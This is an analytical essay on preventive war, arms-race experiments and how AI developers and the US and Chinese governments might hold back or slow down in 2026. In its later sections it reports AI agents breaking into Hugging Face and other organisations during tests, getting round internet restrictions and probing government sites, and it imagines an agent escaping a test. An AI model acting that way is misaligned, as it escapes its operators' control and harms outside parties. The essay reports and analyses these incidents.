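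War becomes possible when programmes are hard to detect. Suppose the rival would lose 10 units if the other side finished a weapon, and 3 units by attacking to prevent it. The rival should attack whenever the evidence puts the chance of a hidden programme above 30 per cent. If it would lose only 1 unit by attacking, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and nine out of ten attacks at that threshold would hit a country with no programme. Debs and Monteiro concluded more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to strike a country that is not arming. The invasion of Iraq fits, because inspectors afterwards found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

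Pearl Harbor fits the model less well. The American naval expansion was a deliberate investment that Congress had approved in public, so under the model the threat of a Japanese attack should have deterred it. Perhaps American leaders thought Japan would not dare fight a country with so much more industry, or judged that they needed the ships anyway because of Germany. If so, openness averts a preventive war only when the arming side also believes its rival would attack.

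### Twelve wars in sixteen transitions

The best-known count is in *Destined for War* (2017), by the American political scientist Graham Allison. He identified 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. He called the danger Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athenian growth. In the four peaceful cases, Spain overtook Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States overtook Britain in the early twentieth, the Soviet Union challenged the United States in the Cold War, and Germany has risen within Europe since 1990.

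Twelve out of 16 is 75 per cent, but this estimates the risk of war only if the 16 cases are a fair sample. Historians remember rivalries that led to great wars and may overlook rising powers that caused no trouble. If Allison's list missed 16 peaceful transitions, the true rate would be 37.5 per cent. Even if the sample were random, 16 cases would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent. The cases are also not independent, since several involve the same countries at different times and both world wars are on the list.

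Other critics have questioned which powers Allison classes as rising and which as ruling. His Harvard colleague Joseph Nye objected that the First World War owed much to German fear of Russia's growing strength, as well as to Germany's challenge to Britain. Japan is also hard to classify in its war with the United States. Allison treats it as the rising power, and it had risen over the previous half-century, but it attacked in 1941 because it expected to fall behind. Allison counts the war as evidence that rising powers are dangerous, whereas Quek treats it as a preventive attack by the side in decline.

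Neither of the two rivalries on the list that began after 1945 has led to a war between the two sides. This is consistent with Powell's condition, under which no power shift is large enough to justify a war that would destroy half or more of what is in dispute. A nuclear war between the superpowers probably would have destroyed that much. But two cases are too few to show that nuclear weapons made the difference, and in one of them, the rise of Germany since 1990, the countries were already allies.

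## Laboratory experiments: who strikes, who arms and who trusts

The players in laboratory experiments on conflict are mostly students competing for small sums, so the difference in how often they fight between two versions of a game is more informative than the rate in either version.

### Fighting before a power shift

Abbink and colleagues had 470 students in Nanjing play their two-stage game, in which a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens today and a share of another 10 tomorrow. In the baseline version, the declining player's chance of winning a fight falls from 80 per cent today to 30 per cent tomorrow. The students played 20 rounds. In most versions they had a randomly chosen partner and role each round, so they could not build a reputation. In the main versions they earned an average of 64 yuan (about $10) for roughly an hour.

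With each offer for today, the rising player also announced what it planned to offer tomorrow. It could change this plan later, except in the binding version, where the computer enforced it. The table shows how often the declining player fought today. A full offer means all of today's 10 tokens or, in the binding version, at least 11 tokens over the two days.

| Version | Prediction | Fought today | Fought today after a full offer |
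|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fight | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller power shift (70% to 30%) | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding promise about tomorrow | Peace | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | Fight | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner and role throughout | Fight | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Fight costs each side 9 tokens, not 5 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fight costs each side 1 token | Fight | 71.8% | 65.2% |

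In theory, the smaller power shift should have turned certain war into certain peace, but it reduced fighting by only about 16 percentage points. It lowered the expected value of a fight only from 11 tokens to 9, though, and a player could get at most about 10 by accepting. The cost of fighting mattered more. Raising it cut the value of a fight to the declining player from 15 tokens to 7, and the rate of fighting fell from 72 to 27 per cent. By the later rounds of the high-cost version, fighting had almost stopped.

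Low offers caused much of the fighting in the versions that should have been peaceful. With the smaller shift, the rising player needs to offer 9 tokens today, but about half of the offers were lower. Some declining players also seem to have cared about fairness. When fighting was expensive, 7 tokens should have satisfied them, but they often fought unless they got 10, which is half of the two days' total. Rising players learned to offer 10. A few declining players in the baseline fought tomorrow, when a fight was worth only 1 token to them and nobody had offered less than 3 in total.

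Promises that the rising player could break had no measurable effect on whether the declining player fought. The declining players were right to ignore them, because rising players in the baseline later paid less than half a token on average. Since roles were assigned at random each time, most students had also played the rising role and knew how tempting it was to pay nothing.

Binding promises reduced fighting by about 12 points, but rising players used them badly. In 42 per cent of cases they offered less than 11 tokens in total, too little to match the value of fighting, and 60 per cent of those offers led to a fight. At other times they offered more than they needed to. In theory, the rising side gets the whole benefit of a binding promise, but rising players averaged 3.6 tokens, about the same as in the baseline, while declining players' average rose from 10.2 to 11.8. This happened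 even though the students knew the odds and costs exactly, which governments do not.

Two minutes of chat reduced fighting more than a binding promise did, even though agreements made in the chat were not binding. Many pairs agreed to split each day's tokens equally. An offer of 5 tokens today led to a fight 66 per cent of the time in the baseline, but only 31 per cent of the time with chat. Accepting 5 tokens today makes little sense unless the declining player expects more tomorrow. The announced plans still had no measurable effect, so players may have trusted the conversation rather than the number their partner entered.

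Other agreements that nobody enforces have had mixed results. Powell objected that the loser of a coin toss could still go to war. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Kimbrough and others in which a non-binding coin toss reduced conflict. They also cite an earlier experiment in which non-binding payments did not reduce it.

### When a longer future makes fighting more likely

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested whether a declining side is more willing to fight when it cares more about later years. Two players divided a prize of 1 in each period. The rising player's chance of winning a fight was 30 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent from then on. A fight cost each player 0.2, and the winner took the whole prize for as long as the game lasted. The chance that the game would continue after each period was 30 per cent for half of the 72 students and 70 per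 cent for the other half.

An early victory is worth more in a longer game because the winner keeps the prize for longer. The table shows the declining player's expected payoffs and how often declining players who had already played against every other student in the session fought in the first period.

| Chance that the game continues | Value of fighting at once | Most it can get by peace | Fought, all offers | Fought, offers of at least 0.7 |
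|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | 1.07 | 51% | 35% |
| 70% | 2.13 | 1.56 | 63% | 61% |

Across all offers, the difference of 12 points might be due to chance (*p* = 0.08 in a one-sided test). The difference after generous offers is clearer, and it matters more for the theory because a stingy offer gives a player reason to fight whether the future is short or long. With a short future, rising players had to offer 0.73 to keep the peace but offered 0.63 on average, which helps explain why half of the declining players fought when the theory predicts that none would.

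The longer future had no overall effect the first time the students played, when the rates were 54 and 55 per cent. The difference appeared only with experience. Tingley also had a university class play the long version, some groups before a lecture on repeated games and others after it. Students who had heard the lecture were about 9 points more likely to fight, but the uncertainty ranged from 5 points less likely to 25 points more. The lecture did not make them noticeably more peaceful, which one might have expected it to do if preventive attacks were simply mistakes.

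This result is consistent with the Nanjing game, where students fought less when they kept the same partner, because those pairs started again every round with the declining player back at its original strength. A rising player who offered too little could therefore expect trouble in the next round. In Tingley's game, the declining player never recovered its strength, so a longer future only meant more time in the weaker position.

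Kai Quek ran experiments to separate the effects of a commitment problem from those of private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength and the other doesn't. A commitment problem sharply increased conflict, and adding private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. These results support Powell's view that rivals who know each other well can still fight, though private information could still cause conflict when power is stable.

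### Striking when there is nothing to gain

The declining player in these games fights for a prize. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) removed the prize to test whether fear alone could cause an attack. Two players accumulated earnings over many rounds, and either could disable the other at any time. The victim lost all its earnings, could earn very little afterwards and could no longer strike back. The attacker gained no money but was safe from then on.

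*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that up to 80 per cent of the subjects struck, although somebody who cared only about money, and believed the same of the other player, would never do so. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found a strong fear of spite but no pure spite, so people were protecting themselves from a danger that hardly existed. Mutual trust reduced the attacks considerably.

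The 2019 experiment added weapons. Students at Monash University in Australia played in fixed pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. In any round, a player could also pay A$1.50 to strike the other. A strike disabled the other player if the attacker had more rockets, only the attacker if the attacker had fewer, and both players if they had the same number. A disabled player lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90 per cent of later ones.

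The students armed and struck, although a player who reasons backwards from the last round should do neither. The rockets earned nothing, and a strike in that round wasted money.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets by each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, arsenals visible | 29 | 13 (45%) | A$7.22 |
| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, arsenals visible | 30 | 21 (70%) | A$2.43 |
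| Same unequal start, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | A$3.27 |

When players started equal and could see each other's arsenals, 12 of the 29 pairs bought rockets in step until the end. Each of these players spent A$12 to stay level, out of lottery winnings of A$20 to A$41. In the other 17 pairs, one player fell behind at some point. Nine players struck as soon as they were one rocket ahead, four waited before striking, and the remaining four pairs stayed peaceful.

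A fearful player who is ahead has a strong reason to strike quickly. A player who waits may lose the lead if the other buys a rocket, and must keep buying rockets to stay safe. A strike costs only A$1.50 and removes the danger permanently. But fear does not explain every strike, since three players struck in the last round, when the other player had fewer rockets and no later round in which to catch up.

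Hiding the arsenals nearly ended the strikes because nobody could be sure of having more rockets. In 16 pairs one player did have more, but none of those 16 players struck. All three strikes disabled both players, and one was a mistake. Secrecy has the opposite effect in Debs and Monteiro's model, where it makes preventive war possible. An attacker in that model is confident that its attack will work but unsure whether it is needed, while an attacker in the rocket game is unsure whether it will survive its own attack.

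Players did not spend less on rockets when arsenals were hidden. A hidden arsenal cannot directly deter the other player, but it can protect its owner from a less well-armed attacker. In the two equal versions, 82 per cent of buyers said afterwards that they had bought rockets for security, and fewer than 5 per cent said that they had wanted to attack. Visible arsenals may still encourage an arms race between players who do not attack. Among pairs without a strike, average spending was A$10.38 when players could see each other's rockets and A$7.96 when they could not. This comparison is weaker, because strikes had removed some of the less well-armed pairs from the visible group.

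When one player started half a rocket ahead, the two could never be equal, so one of them could always strike safely. Nine of the 30 favoured players struck in the first round. In four other pairs, the favoured player neither struck nor armed at first, and the other player overtook and disabled them. Players spent little on rockets, partly because so many games ended early, but even the peaceful pairs spent only A$3.17 per player.

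A larger lead could be safer than a small one. Fifteen of the 21 strikes in the unequal version came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A single purchase can reverse a half-rocket lead before the favoured player reacts, but with the larger gap the leader can see the purchase and still be ahead in the next round. Small leads are also dangerous in Stafford and colleagues' model, though for a different reason.

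To test the effect of trade, Abbink and colleagues let the unequal pairs divide A$7 in each round. Pairs that agreed on a split received their shares instead of their lottery earnings. An equal split gave each player A$3.50, slightly more than the best lottery result, so a player who struck gave up income in every later round. Peaceful pairs failed to agree only four times out of 228, and nearly nine in ten outcomes were equal splits.

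Strikes fell from 70 to 27 per cent, but spending on rockets did not fall. Trade gave players a reason to keep each other in the game but did not remove their fear. It may also have built trust, since every successful division showed players that their partners could be reasonable. The experiment does not separate these two effects. It also tested trade only with an unequal start, so it cannot show how much trade would add when players are equal or their arsenals are hidden.

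### Expecting an attack from a foreigner

The Australian students knew nothing about their partners. *War or Peace?* (2017) examined how 320 students from the United States, China and Japan behaved when they knew their partner's nationality. Each student had 30 seconds to decide whether to press a red button. If neither player pressed it, American students received $14 each. If either did, the first to press received $12 and the other received nothing. Chinese and Japanese students faced similar choices in their own currencies.

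This game is a stag hunt. If each player is equally likely to be first when both press, an American earns more on average by pressing when the chance that the other will press is above 25 per cent. For the Chinese and Japanese payoffs, the threshold is between 18 and 20 per cent. After playing, the students estimated what percentage of each nationality would attack them.

| Students asked | Expected from Americans | Expected from Chinese | Expected from Japanese |
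|---|---|---|---|
| American | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| Chinese | 46% | 34% | 45% |
| Japanese | 57% | 62% | 56% |

All of these averages are above the threshold, so a typical student had reason to strike even against a compatriot. But behaviour varied with nationality. Chinese students struck Japanese partners 20 percentage points more often than Chinese ones, and American partners 12 points more often. Japanese students struck Chinese partners 25 points more often than Japanese ones, and American partners 11 points more often. American students treated all three nationalities alike. In each country, students who expected more attacks from foreigners were more likely to attack them.

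Students who had pressed the red button could then replace it with a blue one, which would protect them equally well but cost both players the same small amount. More than half of those who understood the rules switched, whichever nationality they faced, so their first choice had probably been defensive. But there was some hostility, since 24 per cent of all the Japanese students kept the red button against a Chinese partner, and 15 per cent of the Chinese students kept it against a Japanese one.

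A second experiment tested whether news coverage could change this behaviour. The researchers showed 127 American adults one of two CNN interviews, which described economic relations with China either favourably or unfavourably. Those who saw the unfavourable interview were angrier about China's rise and struck Chinese partners more often. But the evidence for an effect specific to Chinese partners was only marginal (*p* = 0.067). Every participant watched one of the interviews, so the experiment can't clearly show whether the favourable one reassured people, the unfavourable one provoked them, or both.

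### Testing reassurance

If people attack because they expect an attack, a believable sign of peaceful intent should make attacks less likely. In Kydd's theory, two peaceful sides can always reassure each other by holding back first when the stakes are moderate. Yoder and Haynes tested this by giving some players peaceful payoffs and others aggressive ones, without telling players which kind of partner they had. They varied the first-round stakes and the initial chance that a partner was peaceful.

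As Kydd predicted, restraint worked best as a signal when the stakes were moderate, but the effect was much smaller than in theory. Even after the most convincing signals, players remained quite unsure of their partners, and pairs of peaceful players often ended up competing.

Initial distrust was also a greater obstacle than Kydd had claimed. Peaceful players with less initial trust cooperated substantially less often. A government could therefore choose a signal of the right size and still fail because its rival infers too little from it. Yoder and Haynes think this gives some support to offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. They reject the offensive realists' claim that assuming the worst is rational, but accept that people may actually behave this way.

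### From students to governments

Experienced leaders might behave differently from students, but not necessarily more peacefully. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert advisers might come closer to the rocket game's theoretical solution, in which nobody arms. In Tingley's long game, the theoretical solution is to fight. Better reasoning could therefore prevent an arms race in one rivalry and cause a preventive attack in another. Tingley knew of no clear reason why a longer future would have the opposite effect on other groups, but this assumption is untested.

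The small stakes make it risky to apply the rates of fighting to real disputes. Students in the Nanjing game received 5 tokens each round to cover possible losses, and even the worst result cost them very little money. The prospect of nuclear war would presumably make anyone more cautious, which is consistent with the sharp fall in fighting when it cost more tokens. But a raid on an unfinished weapons programme may do the attacker little harm compared with the danger it removes. That is closer to the low-cost version of the game, in which declining players fought 72 per cent of the time.

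The fixed rules also leave out many ways governments create or avoid a crisis, such as slowing or hiding a power shift. Abbink and colleagues expect preventive fights would be more common if today's gains made the rising player stronger tomorrow. In the rocket game, players could buy weapons but not dismantle them, so the experiment shows how pairs got into an arms race but not whether either player would have dared to disarm first.

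Finally, a strike in these games takes money from one anonymous partner and harms nobody outside the pair. A real attack may kill civilians, draw in allies or contaminate neutral countries, which could make a leader more reluctant to strike than a student. But the students paid for their own fights and leaders often don't, which could make leaders more willing to strike.

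## AI developers and governments: who holds back, and on what conditions

AI companies compete for customers, and the United States and China compete over AI for power. Most of the leading companies are American. In both rivalries, whether holding back is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly others would follow a deployment, which is easier to measure than anyone's intentions.

### How fast rivals follow

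The leading American developers release similarly capable models within weeks of one another. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) combines many tests into one score for each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later and Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April. All four scored between 155 and 157, and the margins of error are larger than the differences between them.

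Chinese developers take longer to catch up. Many of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs private, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their strongest systems.

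In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against networks with no active defenders, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned against applying the result to other abilities, and it could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking.

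A developer that deploys first should expect a competitor to deploy a similar system within a year. But the lag does not show whether the follower would have held back if the leader had, because a company responding to an American model could have the same lag as one that would have built the system anyway. A few months' lead may have modest value in ordinary commerce, but much more if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

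Some ways of following a leader depend on the leader's own deployment. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model, which requires access to that model. A company that keeps its system private slows down rivals that use this method. Open release speeds them up, and it cannot be reversed even if two governments later agree to withdraw the model, because nobody can recall the copies.

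### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to Epoch AI, it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about one-thirtieth of the cost. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first model of this kind, whereas an open model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

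Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, call the release a strategic shock to American policymakers because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. They compare it to Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite, which was surprising mainly because of who launched it. Anyone who relied on that assumption about China underestimated the chance that it would respond, which is the fallacy of the last move.

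The chip controls may still have delayed China, as some officials expected, even if they did not stop it, as others expected. DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. One release is not enough to tell how much sooner R1 would have appeared without the controls.

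### Anthropic's conditional promise

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Publishing a safety policy required fairly little sacrifice. No one knows whether these companies would also have followed Anthropic in a long pause, because Anthropic's policy never led to one.

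Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause. It now contains three narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
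| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if several companies are about level and one of them has weak safeguards. The leading American companies were about level in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's scores.

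A developer that promises to match careful competitors is acting like a player in a stag hunt. If it also promises to delay when far ahead, it resembles the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model, who has little to gain by racing. But pausing shrinks the developer's lead, and the promise to delay applies only while that lead lasts. If the nearest competitor is six months behind and keeps working, a complete pause can last at most about six months.

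Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The company argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Slashdot, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments ... if competitors are blazing ahead".

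Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were a weak argument for others to act. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest security standard the company had considered was meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. This was "currently not possible", according to the RAND report that defined the standard.

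The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because from its second version the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that it would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits high risk and deploying anyway will attract less attention than breaking a pledge to pause, which would have caused a scandal. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

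In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. If he is right, the policy change has made future promises less credible, including those from other AI companies.

On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic wrote in its version history that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show how it had reduced the risks. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The timing suggests that Anthropic relaxed a promise just as keeping it was about to become burdensome, but it fits equally well with the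 company's explanation that the thresholds had proved too ambiguous. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

The remaining commitments are easier to check than to enforce. Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, and since April a trust separate from the company's management has been able to request an outside review of one. Anthropic still writes the reports, sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Its board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and need not publish the new version before the day it takes effect. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the February text three times. One revision made explicit that the company can pause whenever it sees fit, but did not commit it to doing so.

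### Pauses that companies made alone

In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Within months, two companies each stopped some of their work on their own. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

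The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Made public in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
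| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and riskier settings for reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the riskier settings |
| About 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until confident of additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |

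Giving up a product launch probably hurt OpenAI more than losing two weeks of training, since competitors could win its customers in the meantime. It is also the easiest of these acts to check, because outsiders can see that a product has not appeared but cannot see whether a company has stopped training. OpenAI can end its September pause when it chooses, because it decides for itself whether the new safeguards are good enough.

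Rivals kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental one on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, on 30 September. These releases are weak evidence that the companies refused to follow OpenAI in pausing, because they must have done most of the work earlier. Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series, and Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns. Anthropic paused soon after OpenAI, but it had its own incidents to deal with.

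These pauses are therefore weak evidence about trust. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has reason to stop them whatever its competitors do, and it may also fear lawsuits or regulation. The immediate cause of OpenAI's September pause is also uncertain. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got round internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer.

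### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, employees signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They may have risked their careers by signing, but they cannot bind their employers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were AI's growing part in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

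An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps, set out in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

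Anthropic committed itself only to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan, which is to give outside evaluators access to the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes this access as permanent. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Evaluators can check the pledge, since they can report whether they have been let in and whether a company trains its models as it claims. But the pledge does not oblige either company to slow down, and because the companies give up fairly little by making it, it is a weak signal of their intentions.

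The second step would restrain companies more, but Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it were legally difficult and needed government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so the commitment problem here is partly legal, and a government could remove that part.

Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. If China keeps its own pace, a slowdown can therefore gain no more time than the length of America's lead. Suppose America leads by six months and halves its pace. China catches up after a year, when America is six months behind where it would have been. If America slowed down more, China would catch up sooner, but the delay would still be six months. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", which is longer than any of the lags measured for 2025 and 2026.

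A longer delay would require China to slow down too. Amodei favours tighter chip controls and measures against the theft and unauthorised distillation of models, which might slow China without its consent. They would also make his third step harder, because Beijing would be negotiating a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

The other companies' support was limited. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow. He said companies could still withhold new capabilities from the public. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's delay as evidence that a company could act when it had to. Meanwhile the companies kept raising money for growth. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering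 and that xAI had raised $20 billion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He also claimed that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepted that it sometimes had, but thought that at other times it had not, or had had no real choice. He also objected that a company that races to set a good example encourages others to race. The statements and sacrifices do not reveal Anthropic's motives, since a company that cared only about its reputation might have made both.

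### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported, and promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he nevertheless signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

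A signatory that broke the accord would mainly risk damage to its reputation, and perhaps the president's displeasure. The auditors could make a breach easier to detect, depending on what they are allowed to see and publish. But a company can comply while developing AI as fast as it likes, so the accord would not solve the problem Amodei described even if every signatory kept to it.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. According to Reuters, China said only that it valued the American use of the term, and its own statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be a matter of style, or it may mean that the Americans want to discuss extraordinarily powerful future systems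 while the Chinese want to discuss AI in general, including trade in chips.

Neither government announced a limit on what it would build, so neither had a promise of restraint to break. Either can also stop attending the talks with little consequence. The incident channel could still be useful, because each government could tell the other what it thinks it has seen. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this kind of information can prevent a single misreading from ending cooperation permanently. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could tell Beijing before Beijing took it for a deliberate attack.
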